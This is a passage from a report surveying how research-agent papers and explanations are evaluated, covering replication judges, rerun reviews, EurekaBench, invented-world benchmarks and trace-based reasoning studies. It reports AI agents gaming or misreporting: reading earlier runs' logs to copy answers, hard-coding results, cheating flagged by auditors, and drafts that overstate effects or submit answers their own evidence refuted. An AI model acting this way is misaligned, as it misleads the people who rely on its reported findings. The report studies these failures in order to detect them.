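To test the judge, Falck and colleagues compared it with a simpler one that used the same instructions for every task. They picked ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed strongly and asked 19 experts to rank six attempts at a task from best to worst. The experts sided with the main judge on 63% of the disputed pairs of attempts, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.109).

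The researchers also measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On a second try, the main judge matched its own rankings much better (0.66) than it matched the experts' (0.19). If there are no ties, 0.19 means putting about 60% of pairs in the same order. Agreement among the experts was also low, at 0.30, and everyone would probably agree more on less contentious tasks.

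A second study looked at attempts where the judge had put Faraday far ahead of both rivals. Experts who didn't know which agent had made each attempt ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 cases, compared with about 14 expected by chance. So people can usually see the large differences the judge finds. This doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average, and smaller differences deserve more doubt because Faraday's training rewarded high scores from this same judge.

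#### What a replication score leaves out

A high score doesn't mean that the original claim is true, because two of the five grades depend on matching the published figure or supporting the published claim. An agent that carefully tested a false claim and reported that the claim failed could score lower than one that found a way to confirm it. Falck and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using famous papers whose results they expected to replicate. They acknowledge that a larger collection of papers would need judges that can recognize when a result does not replicate.

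Falck and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten of the tasks in two ways, once with a different dataset and once with a different claim, usually the reverse of the original. One original paper had reported that Adam, a widely used training method, can become unstable without a step called bias correction, and the rewritten version claimed that training goes just as well without it. Faraday scored higher than Codex on 19 of the 20 rewritten tasks, which the researchers treat as a weak sign that it can innovate. But if the original finding was right, an honest replication should often contradict the rewritten paper. The score does not distinguish an agent that is better at research from one that is better at producing whatever the paper asserts. The researchers also never compared the judge with human experts on these tasks.

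PaperBench and Replica both apply replication to research by humans. The same method would be at least as useful for agents' own papers, because rebuilding the work could expose hard-coded results that rerunning the code would repeat. Rebuilding would also show whether the paper describes the work well enough for someone else to use.

### Having another model rerun the study

In the most careful recent example, an agent's paper must pass a rerun before the agent can finish it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol choose its own research questions and run five studies on public data, such as satellite measurements of forests and wetlands. After each first draft, Claude Opus 5.5 reran the study and wrote a review, and the research agent had two hours to respond.

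A reviewer model from another company is less likely to share the author model's blind spots or favor its style. ResearchArena hints at such favoritism, as Codex gave its own papers a full point more than Claude Code's, while the other two agents preferred Claude Code's. But Codex's papers also had far fewer mismatches, and Codex may have penalized mismatches more heavily than the other agents did.

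Fujimura's reviewer ran everything on a copy of the draft and its files, which left the originals unchanged. A single command regenerated all the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model, whose answers might vary between runs. The research agent had to save its plans before running the experiments that used them, and it could add to its records but not rewrite them. It listed the evidence for each claim and marked which claims were exploratory. The research agent also recorded the software environment. Fixing the exact library versions, known as pinning the environment, prevents a later version from changing a result or breaking the code.

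The reviewer reproduced the numbers in all five drafts, taking between 20 and 73 minutes for each review. It also listed 40 problems, and the most important were about interpretation. One draft opened with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had given different results. In another, the agent tested whether embeddings, which are numerical summaries of satellite data, help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. As a control, it shuffled the embeddings so that they no longer corresponded to the right places. The shuffled embeddings changed the results as much as the real ones did, but the draft still presented the effect as real. The agent had written a rule for this situation before seeing the results but did not apply it.

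Every number in that draft was correct, but after the review the agent changed its main conclusion to say it had not established any effect of the embeddings. This correction matters far more than the successful rerun to someone deciding whether to use the embeddings.

Five small studies from one system can't show how often agents' papers are reproducible. Fujimura used newer models than ResearchArena and required much better records, so either difference could explain its better results. Nobody reviewed the final versions, so some of the 40 problems may remain despite the agent's changes.

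Fujimura also promised in advance to report every run, which prevents people from showing only the best papers. The team behind The AI Scientist-v2, by contrast, picked out the most promising papers before submitting them to a workshop. Fujimura departed from the plan once, after seeing three of the results, by counting an earlier pilot as one of the five runs and dropping the last planned run. The paper discloses this change.

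### A checklist for an agent's paper

1. Compare every number with the result files, and make sure the logs show real training runs.
2. Read the code to see whether it carries out the method in the paper, and look for results written in as constants.
3. Look up the references, and compare the experiments in the plan with those the agent ran.
4. Check that the agent used the full dataset and the metrics it was given.
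5. Go through the discarded attempts, and find out whether the agent used test scores to choose the winner.
6. Have a model from another family rerun a copy of the study in the recorded software environment.
7. Ask whether the conclusions follow from all the results, including controls and planned tests that came out badly.
8. Before building on an important claim, replicate the experiment from its description and test the conclusion on new data.

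## Testing whether an agent can explain what it found

A paper can pass every check on its numbers and still give the wrong reason for them. To test the reason, researchers can ask an agent for a program that makes predictions and a written explanation of why those predictions should hold, then grade the two separately. A computer can grade the program by comparing its predictions with held-out data, but the explanation is harder to grade because a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one.

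### Grading an explanation by what follows from it

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to test whether agents can explain what they find. Its 26 tasks, developed with ten scientists, are based on partly solved research problems in neuroscience, geophysics, plasma physics, astrophysics, computer science and chemistry. Each task starts from observations that challenge current understanding, and the agent has to find the mechanism behind them.

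One problem is about Antarctic ice shelves, the floating edges of the ice sheet. Ice flows like a very thick liquid, and it deforms differently when compressed than when stretched. The agent gets the scientific background, the puzzling observations and software for solving the equations of ice flow. It can change the ice's viscosity (its resistance to flow), the shape of the shelf or the conditions at its edges, and see what speeds and thicknesses result. As with every problem, it has four hours, one GPU and up to 1,000 steps. It can search the web, but the researchers block access to the papers the problem is based on.

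At the end, the agent submits a written explanation of the mechanism, a program that implements it, and a log of its experiments, including failed ones. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, check whether the mechanism contradicts any basic assumption of the field. For ice, one such assumption might be that viscosity is never negative. A computer runs the program on held-out data and scores each set of predictions from 0 to 1.

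The judges also answer yes-or-no questions about what a perfect mechanism would explain. The benchmark has 306 of these insight questions. Nine are about the ice shelves and cover, for example, why squeezed and stretched ice behave differently, whether ice resists flow equally in every direction, and what scientists would have to measure to work out its viscosity. To answer yes, a judge must show step by step how the insight follows from the agent's mechanism. The judge can run new experiments in the simulator, but can't change the mechanism or rely on its own knowledge of the subject.

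Suppose an agent fits a separate viscosity at every point on the shelf until the predicted speeds match the measured ones. Its program may predict further measurements from that shelf well, but nobody could use it to work out why compression and extension differ. Another agent might trace the difference to the way ice crystals line up as the ice stretches. Its predictions might be no better, but its mechanism would imply that stretched ice resists flow more in some directions than in others, which some of the questions cover.

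The combined score for a task is

(prediction points + insight points) / (prediction criteria + insight questions)

if the mechanism satisfies every constraint, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three prediction criteria and nine insight questions, and an agent earns 1.5 points on the first and 4 on the second. Its score is 5.5/12, or 46%. A single violated constraint reduces this to 0. The final score is the average over the two judges, so if only one of them sees a violation, the agent gets about 23%. Insight makes up three quarters of the score in this example, simply because there are more questions about it.

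### Similar predictions, fewer insights

The human scores in the table are for the best mechanisms that scientists had found so far.

| | Prediction | Insight | Combined | Problems with a violated constraint (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 63.7% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 29.8% | 15 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 28.7% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 27.3% | 15 |
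| GPT 5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 19.4% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 18.4% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 14.6% | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 12.9% | 16 |

The two best agents predicted almost as well as the human mechanisms but supported far fewer insights. No agent surpassed human scientists on prediction in these results, although according to the paper's abstract, agents do.

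Fable 5.1 and Astra had the same prediction score, but their insight scores differed by 13 points. Geng and colleagues also compared agents in pairs on each problem, leaving out ties. On average, the agent with better predictions had the lower insight score in 40% of the comparisons. This would happen about half the time if prediction and insight were unrelated, so the prediction score is only a weak guide to insight.

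The combined score also hides the difference, because Astra broke constraints on fewer problems than Fable did. Every agent except Astra broke at least one constraint on more than half of the problems. This count is fairly strict, since it includes any problem where either judge found a violation, but the human mechanisms had no violations under the same rule.

Experts who read the mechanisms and logs of Fable and Astra on neuroscience and plasma physics problems saw four kinds of failure:

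- **Unjustified choices.** On a problem about how a roundworm navigates, an agent chose which neurons to treat as the steering signal without showing that they control steering.
- **Fitting instead of explaining.** On a problem about how the worm forages, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the output matched the target, and then presented the result as the mechanism.
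- **Doubts left untested.** On a fusion reactor problem, Fable recognized that an effect might be an artifact of the simulation but did not change the setting that would have shown whether it was.
- **Stopping at an observation.** On the same problem, Astra saw how the plasma responded to changes in temperature and density, but did not explore whether a different kind of turbulence would improve the reactor.

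The first failure may be partly the benchmark's fault. In its submission on the navigation problem, Astra pointed out that the documentation never defined the steering signal or the neurons to read it from. Astra asked for clarification and said that it had not established a mechanism. Fable chose the neurons itself, said so, and based its explanation on them. Neither had a good option, and an agent that honestly reports it has not established a mechanism can hardly earn insight points.

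The experts also saw good science. Agents sometimes dropped hypotheses that the evidence contradicted, and Astra ran a careful control on the worm's nervous system. It held a neuron's starting voltage fixed while changing the balance of its inputs. The response to a rhythmic signal became about 36 times smaller, so voltage alone could not explain the change.

### How fair is the comparison with human scientists?

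*EurekaBench* gives the humans an advantage. Some of its questions come from insights in the papers behind the problems, and the benchmark grades the human mechanisms on those questions. Ching-Yao Lai, for example, is an author of both the benchmark and the 2025 *Science* paper behind the ice-shelf problem. Other questions come from issues that the papers left open, which may be why the humans scored well below 100%. An agent also gets no points for discovering something important that nobody thought to ask about.

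Agents also did much better when they knew the questions in advance. Geng and colleagues tested this with Fable on two problems. The insight part of the combined score rose by 32.5 percentage points on a problem about the worm's neurons and by 15.8 on the fusion problem. Telling the agent only that a good mechanism should open up new research raised it by 10.0 and 7.9 points. Some of the gap seems to come from agents not knowing what to look for, although an agent that has seen the questions can also write its explanation to suit the judges.

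Choosing the question is part of research, so it is reasonable to hide the questions from the agents. But the human scientists had far longer than the agents' four hours to find out which questions mattered. A fairer comparison would give agents weeks, or give human experts an unfamiliar problem and the same four-hour limit.

Generous judging probably makes the agents look better than they are. Each question states the insight the judge has to look for, and a judge that already knows the subject may fill a gap in the argument without noticing. The experts' reviews suggest that some grades were too high. One fusion expert preferred Fable's submission to the others they had reviewed, but thought it was closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

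Insight scores also fell under a stricter test, in which the judges could not use the simulator. An insight counted only if the agent had stated it and run an experiment specifically to test it. Fable's score dropped from 42.4% to 22.7%, so many of its original points came from conclusions that a judge could draw from the mechanism but that Fable had not stated and tested itself. Those points are still some evidence of reusability, because a mechanism that lets someone else reach new conclusions is useful even if its discoverer missed them.

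Because these biases work in opposite directions, the exact size of the gap between agents and humans doesn't mean much. The gap between Fable and Astra is more informative, because both had the same time, questions and judges.

### Invented worlds with known rules

In an invented world, the researchers know the right explanation because they wrote it, and the agent can't recall it from a paper. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 such worlds for *DiscoverPhysics* and tested 11 models on them in May. Some worlds have unusual forces between particles, and others have invisible particles or an extra dimension. The agent places test particles and watches how they move. After a fixed number of rounds, it submits a short explanation and a program that predicts the particles' paths. A computer scores the predictions, and Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation against criteria written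 by experts.

GPT-5.5 made the best predictions, with about a fifth of the error of Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had the highest explanation score, but it was practically tied with GPT-5.5, at 0.61 to 0.59 with a standard error of 0.03 on each. When the researchers varied the number of rounds, GPT-5.5 explained the worlds better than Opus at two, four and eight rounds. Its explanations stopped improving after four rounds, while its predictions kept getting better. Opus kept improving on both and scored higher on explanation at 16 rounds.

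Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5.5's tendency to settle on a law early and then refine its parameters. Someone who wants to know where a particle will go next would prefer GPT-5.5. But refining the parameters of a law that leaves out an invisible particle won't reveal the particle, and the strongest models consistently failed on worlds with this kind of hidden structure.

*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from the British research funder the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), scores agents only on their explanations. It has five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five hidden rules, which would make no sense on Earth. The paper's harness, Albert, uses separate agents to propose hypotheses, choose between them and run the experiments, and has up to 24 hours to submit a theory. Graders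 based on Gemini and GPT models then count how many rules the theory states exactly, and people check many of the results.

In June, GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. In the other three worlds, neither found more than three of the five. The older models scored much lower, so models had quickly improved at finding hidden rules over about six months.

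Two features of the scoring make these results look better than a typical run. The benchmark doesn't penalize false rules, so a theory with three true rules and two invented ones scores as well as one with only the three true rules. Someone relying on the first theory would be wrong two times in five. The benchmark also reports the best of three runs in each world. If an agent had an even chance of finding each of five rules, independently, it would find an average of 2.5 in a single run but about 3.4 in the best of three.

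Rowstron and Chadha also found that some agents tried to read the logs of earlier runs when they had access to them. The logs were useful evidence, but an agent that copies a rule from them can explain the world perfectly without having discovered anything. The submitted theory would not reveal the copying, so the researchers isolated the runs from one another.

### Rediscovering published findings

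Published research also offers known answers, and they are about the real world. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, February 2026) gave agents the research questions and datasets from 30 recent papers on the behavior of language models, but not the original experimental design or the conclusion. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest in the middle.

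To grade a conclusion, GPT-5.2 breaks it into single claims and does the same for the published result. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The final score, F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If three of an agent's five claims are correct and they cover three of the paper's four claims, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 67%. Unlike ARIA's count, this scoring method penalizes false claims. The automatic grades agreed fairly well with human grades on a sample.

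The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7, and Codex with GPT-5 averaged 41.9. Most of these runs took place in August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The failures are still informative because they were mostly in planning the experiments and drawing conclusions, and less often in the code. One paper tested whether models make biased medical predictions based on a patient's race. The researchers removed every hint of race from the patients' notes, added back a single label, and compared the predictions for different labels. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues, so they could not isolate the label's effect. Two of the four agents scored zero on this task.

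FIRE-Bench also has evidence on how often grading against a known answer misses a good idea. Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' claims that the original papers did not support. Depending on the agent, 4.5% to 10.9% of these were plausible alternatives, and most contradicted the paper or did not address the question. Unforeseen insights were therefore rare among these agents, though better agents may produce them more often. As with replication scores, when a claim contradicts the paper, the paper may be wrong.

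As this report uses the terms, the benchmark mostly grades findings, although its full title mentions "scientific insights". An agent can get full marks for reporting that accuracy dips in the middle of a text without knowing why.

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in June, requires agents to reproduce more of the original argument. It has 40 tasks from ten fields, each based on a paper hidden from the agent. Agents receive raw data and related literature and write a full report. GPT-5.1 grades the report on weighted criteria that experts drew from the paper. A score of 50 means the report matches the paper, and higher scores mean it goes further. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the agents, at 21.5.

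In one task, agents had to estimate how reliably a quantum computer runs random circuits. The agent OpenClaw found that reliability falls as the circuits get longer, and earned most of the points for that trend. It left out the paper's error model, which explains the trend and lets engineers predict how reliably a new circuit will run from the error rates of its operations. OpenClaw scored 27.45 on the task, the highest of any agent.

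Most agents' reports scored above 70 for professionalism, but these scores had little relation to how much of the paper's evidence the agents recovered. A low score doesn't always mean poor work, because one of the most common errors was using a different experimental procedure from the paper's, and a different procedure can be just as good. *ResearchClawBench* allows for better results than the paper's, but its criteria still come from what the paper did.

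### Can AI judges recognize a good explanation?

Most of these benchmarks depend on AI judges, which are better at some parts of evaluation than others. In October, *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared an AI judge with experts in evaluating agents' attempts to follow up on existing research. The judge agreed with the experts in all 41 cases on whether a submission had pursued the direction it was supposed to. But the researchers concluded that only experts could judge scientific merit.

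One case shows why explanations are difficult for AI judges to assess. An expert complained that an agent's paper summarized earlier work without saying how that work had motivated the new method. The AI judge gave the paper good marks on this point, with high confidence, because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. Those comparisons did not explain why the method took the form it did. The judge gave credit for the kind of passage where a reason usually appears, even though the reason was missing.

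Narrow questions reduce this problem because a judge has much less room for error in deciding whether a theory includes a specific rule than in deciding whether it is insightful. But someone must know the rule in advance, so these questions can't be used to test real discoveries.

*TruthInsightBench* (2026) grades the evidence for a claim, so it doesn't need a known answer. Its criteria include whether others can check the evidence, whether the conclusion survives reasonable changes to the analysis, and whether the agent tested competing explanations with controls. The claim must also add to earlier work and be something future observations could refute. Unforeseen insights and well-supported negative results can both score well. However, the judge has to decide whether a control rules out a competing explanation, which is much harder than matching a theory to a list.

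### Letting another agent use the explanation

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests an explanation by measuring whether a second agent can use it to make good predictions, rather than by judging the text. The first agent, the scientist, runs ten experiments in a simulated setting, such as measuring the length of dugongs (large sea mammals) at different ages, and then writes an explanation. The second agent, the novice, reads the explanation and predicts new outcomes without running any experiments. A length limit on the explanation discourages the scientist from simply passing on its data.

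This comes close to a direct test of reusable insight, because a fluent but empty explanation would not help the novice. In the original tests, GPT-4o played the novice and made larger errors than the scientists, so some of what the scientists had learned did not get into their explanations. The explanations helped with animal growth but much less with people's moral judgments. These results date from January 2025 and used earlier models, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

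*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) tested a newer system on seven of the ten settings in August. It left out two of the other three, including the one on moral judgments, because a language model plays the human participants in them. An agent that does well in those settings may have learned another model's preferences rather than how people decide.

The novice's score needs a control because the novice may already know the subject. GPT-4o, for example, could reasonably guess how animals grow without any help. Gandhi and colleagues partly address this by measuring errors relative to a guess based on the average outcome. A more direct control would give the same novice no explanation, or a few raw measurements that take up as much text as the explanation. The difference in scores would show how much the explanation helped.

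Good predictions from the novice also don't prove that the scientist explained why the pattern holds. The scientist could write that dugongs grow quickly at first and then level off near a certain length, and add a formula. The novice could then predict the length of any dugong in the simulation without knowing what makes growth slow down. To test whether the novice was given a cause, researchers could change the setting after the scientist has finished, for example by halving the food supply, and ask the novice what happens. A novice with only the formula would have to guess, but one that had been told how growth depends on food could work out that the animals should level off at a shorter length.

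## How agents reason during their experiments

An agent can reach a correct answer while ignoring its own data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, after deleting that gene from the dataset. The agent noticed that the gene, PECAM1, was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and got full marks on the benchmark. Because the answer didn't come from the data, it gives no reason to trust the agent on a new question that it can't answer from memory or by elimination.

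Researchers can study how an agent reached its answer by reading its trace, a record of what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned.

### From a trace to a graph

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) reports on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts, while others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as which ions a solution contains. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses.

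For a sample of 626 traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled what the agent did at each step:

- hypothesis: a candidate explanation
- test: an action that seeks information
- evidence: what a tool returned
- judgment: an interpretation of the evidence
- update: a revision of a hypothesis
- commitment: settling on an answer that the evidence doesn't yet fully support

In a second pass, it drew arrows between related steps, and had to back each one with a quotation from the trace.

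Suppose an agent suspects that a solution contains silver. In a graph of the agent's reasoning, one arrow runs from this hypothesis to a test, adding chloride, and another runs from the test to the evidence that no white solid forms. A third arrow, marked "contradicts", runs from the evidence back to the hypothesis. A fourth runs from the hypothesis to a revised one, which the agent then tests. In a straight chain, the agent instead adds chloride, measures the acidity, does a flame test and answers. Each test has an arrow to its result, but no arrow connects a result to a hypothesis, so the graph doesn't show that the results affected the answer.

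Ríos-García and colleagues then counted the traces that contained certain patterns:

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis without a test | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |
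| No hypothesis ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |

### What the percentages count

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, which makes it a poor measure of how many results agents ignored. If each trace had 20 results and each result had a 5% chance of going unused, 64% of traces would contain an unused one. The labelling rules also count every tool output as evidence, even a message confirming that a file was saved. This may be why the share was highest (82%) in tasks with a known procedure and lowest (60%) in those that required hypotheses, and why Claude, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, seems to ignore evidence more often than GPT-OSS-120B.

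The 26% covers all traces, including those where the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. Claude revised a refuted hypothesis in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, so it probably responded to contradictions more often than not.

The labelling method probably exaggerates the failures. Many of them are missing arrows, and the labeller had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure of. It also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could miss an agent's use of evidence much later in the trace. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but checking existing labels is a poor way to find missing ones. The paper is also inconsistent. Its appendix text gives rates of revision after refutation of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, about a tenth and a twentieth of the rates in its table.

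Some failures are clear from a single trace. In one, Claude proposed a molecule and simulated its spectrum, which showed a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had three. Claude wrote that the compound could not be the molecule it had proposed, then submitted that molecule anyway. In another, it retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but kept guessing without consulting the list.

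A trace may also leave out the reasoning that mattered. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a pattern in the prompt, such as the correct option always being (A), can sway models' answers without being mentioned in their explanations. A model can also correct an error without showing that it did. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) gives the example of a calculator that returns 29 when the right value is 30. If the model carries on with 30 without calling the tool again, it has corrected the error, but a program that looks for visible checks will report that it never checked.

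### The model, the harness and repeated attempts

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines success. They first gave each model 20 to 25 reasoning questions per domain, plus separate questions about knowledge, and assumed that the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then used these abilities to predict success on the research tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

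The paper concludes that better harnesses alone can't fix the agents' reasoning, but it compared only two harnesses, which differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. The models ranged from one released in 2024 to a much stronger one from 2025. As in Li's dashcam experiments, the share of variance a factor explains depends on which options are compared.

A harness that changes how an agent handles evidence can have a larger effect. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) required an agent to register each hypothesis with a probability, which the agent could change only by attaching evidence that passed a check. The agent could declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In July, Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this harness with an ordinary planning agent on a question about crystal structures, using GPT-5.5 for both. The ordinary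 agent spent 83% of its labelled steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. With the new harness, when the agent moved on from an evidence step, it updated a belief next 78% of the time.

Some of that increase comes from the harness, which provides a tool for updating beliefs, and each agent was run only three times. But the updates did redirect the research. On a related question, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, and tests reduced it to 0.14. The explanation that replaced it fell from 0.58 to 0.18, and the agent looked elsewhere. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned, which could mean that the agent judged well or that it tested its favored hypotheses less strictly.

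To see whether a better start would help, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of an earlier run. The harness replayed the steps, including the tool calls, and the agent continued from there. When agents had to build a machine learning model, one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate. When they had to identify ions or molecules, they improved only if they got all but the last step or two. The same amount of a failed run cut their success rate to 12% or less. Some of this drop may be unrelated to reasoning, because the replayed experiments use up the limited sample in the ion task.

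According to the paper's abstract, the bad patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. However, the paper reports only success rates for this experiment, and those rose.

The researchers also measured the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task. For ions and molecules, this chance fell below 5% within four to six attempts. A steep fall was likely because the experiment used only tasks that agents solved 20% to 80% of the time. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.5⁵). The figure would have stayed at 50% if agents had always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, but the experiment excluded tasks they always solved.

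### Newer models and human scientists

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on newer models. It built similar graphs from 119 runs on 12 tasks, including runs by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. In these graphs, only the result of an executed action can support or refute a claim, so an agent gets no credit for writing about tests it never ran. The paper also reports how often agents acted as a share of their opportunities to do so, which avoids the problem with the 68%. GPT-5.6 repaired or explained 43% of the ideas that evidence contradicted, GPT-5.5 56%, Kimi K3 62% and GLM-5.2 67%. These figures come from 5 to 12 runs per model, all on one benchmark.

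The agents were much worse at judging whether their changes had helped. When they claimed an improvement, they had beaten their best result so far only 16% of the time on a task about training a language model faster, and 29% of the time in chip design. In the training task, rerunning the same program changed the loss by more than most edits did. Of the follow-up experiments, 60% built on a claimed improvement that wasn't real.

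This method can't score reasoning that isn't in the logs. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.08 out of 1 for experiments that answered a question it had written down or led to a clear verdict, but Shi and colleagues note that models score low on this measure when their logs omit their reasoning.

Zhang and Li tested whether agents' answers followed the data by changing the data. They gave agents 18 questions about single-cell biology. The Claude agents, which ran Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. When the researchers reversed the evidence so that it pointed to a different option, the agents followed it in only 61% of runs. Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, though a biologist might also distrust data that contradict a well-known fact. On the ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless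 codes raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyze the data, but they often answered from what they already knew instead.

Nobody seems to have labelled human scientists' work in the same way, so it is unclear whether people would do better. Psychologists have studied a much simpler task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was any increasing sequence. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), people whose first guess was right had tried an average of 1.79 triples that conflicted with their current hypothesis for every one that fit it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first guess was wrong.

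Many people also fail to test their ideas properly, but looking for confirmation isn't always a mistake. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) explains that a test someone expects to succeed can still refute a hypothesis that is too broad. If the rule were "increasing even numbers" and someone believed it was "increasing numbers", trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the error.

### Does the process matter if the result can be checked?

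In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how people discover an idea from how they justify it. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it fit the evidence. By the same reasoning, if a proof checker accepts an agent's proof, it doesn't matter how many contradictions the agent ignored while finding it.

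Process scores may also add little once the result is known. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,255 attempts to write a software test that detects a bug. AI judges rated how well each agent had worked, and the researchers checked whether the ratings helped predict which tests would pass a hidden check. To pass, a test had to fail on the buggy code, succeed once the bug was fixed, and still fail after an unrelated change.

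The researchers measured prediction by AUC, the chance of ranking a random good test above a random bad one. Ratings from four smaller judges did not clearly improve predictions based on the visible result and the cost. A judge with 32 billion parameters raised AUC by 0.05, but by only 0.02 once the prediction included simple counts such as the number of files read. Larger judges might add more, and the agents were also small models. The hidden check was far more informative. Only 208 of the 722 tests that correctly failed on the buggy code passed this check.

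One reason to examine how agents reason is that most checks test only part of what an agent claims. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (September 2026), Chauhan gave Claude Code agents data from simulated worlds with slightly altered physical laws. One agent's analysis suggested that drag grew with speed to the power of about 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6, but the agent reported ordinary linear drag because that was simpler. It still passed the prediction test, although its law would give wrong answers at much higher speeds. This is one case from a small, unfinished study, but *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes something similar in particle physics. In 8 of 28 episodes, agents reached results that looked right through reasoning that failed when conditions changed.

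The record can also reveal cheating that the score doesn't show. Shi and colleagues' method flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which a benchmark's auditors had found cheating. It flagged about a dozen other runs, partly because it also looks for practices such as keeping only the best-scoring random seed.

*EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on earth science and natural hazards, gives the answer and the documented process equal weight. But a fixed weighting doesn't suit every kind of result. A correct proof deserves full marks even if the process that led to it was chaotic, and a wrong explanation shouldn't earn half marks just because the work was careful.

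Results alone are enough to judge proofs, puzzle solutions and anything else for which an exact check covers the whole claim. They are nearly enough to judge faster code or a more accurate model, if someone tests it on fresh data under realistic conditions. Otherwise, readers need the record of the agent's experiments to see how many attempts it discarded.

For explanations and general laws, the process matters because nobody can test every case they cover. An agent that leaves an obvious doubt untested, as some did in EurekaBench, gives others less reason to rely on its explanation in a new case. Process matters even more for negative results. If an agent reports that a drug has no effect, the only support for that claim is how well the agent looked for an effect.

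Even then, reading the trace is not always enough. Zhang and Li point out that two agents could produce identical traces on the original data even though only one would change its answer if the evidence were reversed. A judge that sees only those traces has to give both agents the same score. When Zhang and Li showed AI judges the runs on reversed data along with the original answer key, the judges usually preferred the agents that had ignored the evidence. To find out whether a conclusion depends on the data, someone has to change the data and run the agent again.

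## Whether lessons from one task help on the next

The most direct test of reusable insight is to give an agent's notes from one task to a fresh agent working on a different task, and see whether it does better than an agent without them. Unlike in a transfer test, only the notes carry over, and the fresh agent has to use them to build its own solution.

To test whether lessons from one task help on the next, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing at least three groups of agents. One gets the written lessons, one gets nothing, and one gets the raw record of the earlier work, to show whether writing the lessons added anything. A fourth group should get lessons from an unrelated task as a placebo, since any sensible advice might make an agent more careful.

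### Erasing an agent's memory halfway

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the reuse of lessons, both within a task and between tasks. In June and July, they gave seven models 36 tasks, such as training a small model, speeding up a sorting program or writing GPU code. Each task lasts 2 to 12 hours and starts from a program that is correct but deliberately poor. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how the result compares with that program and with an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs, and the model calls cost about $100,000.

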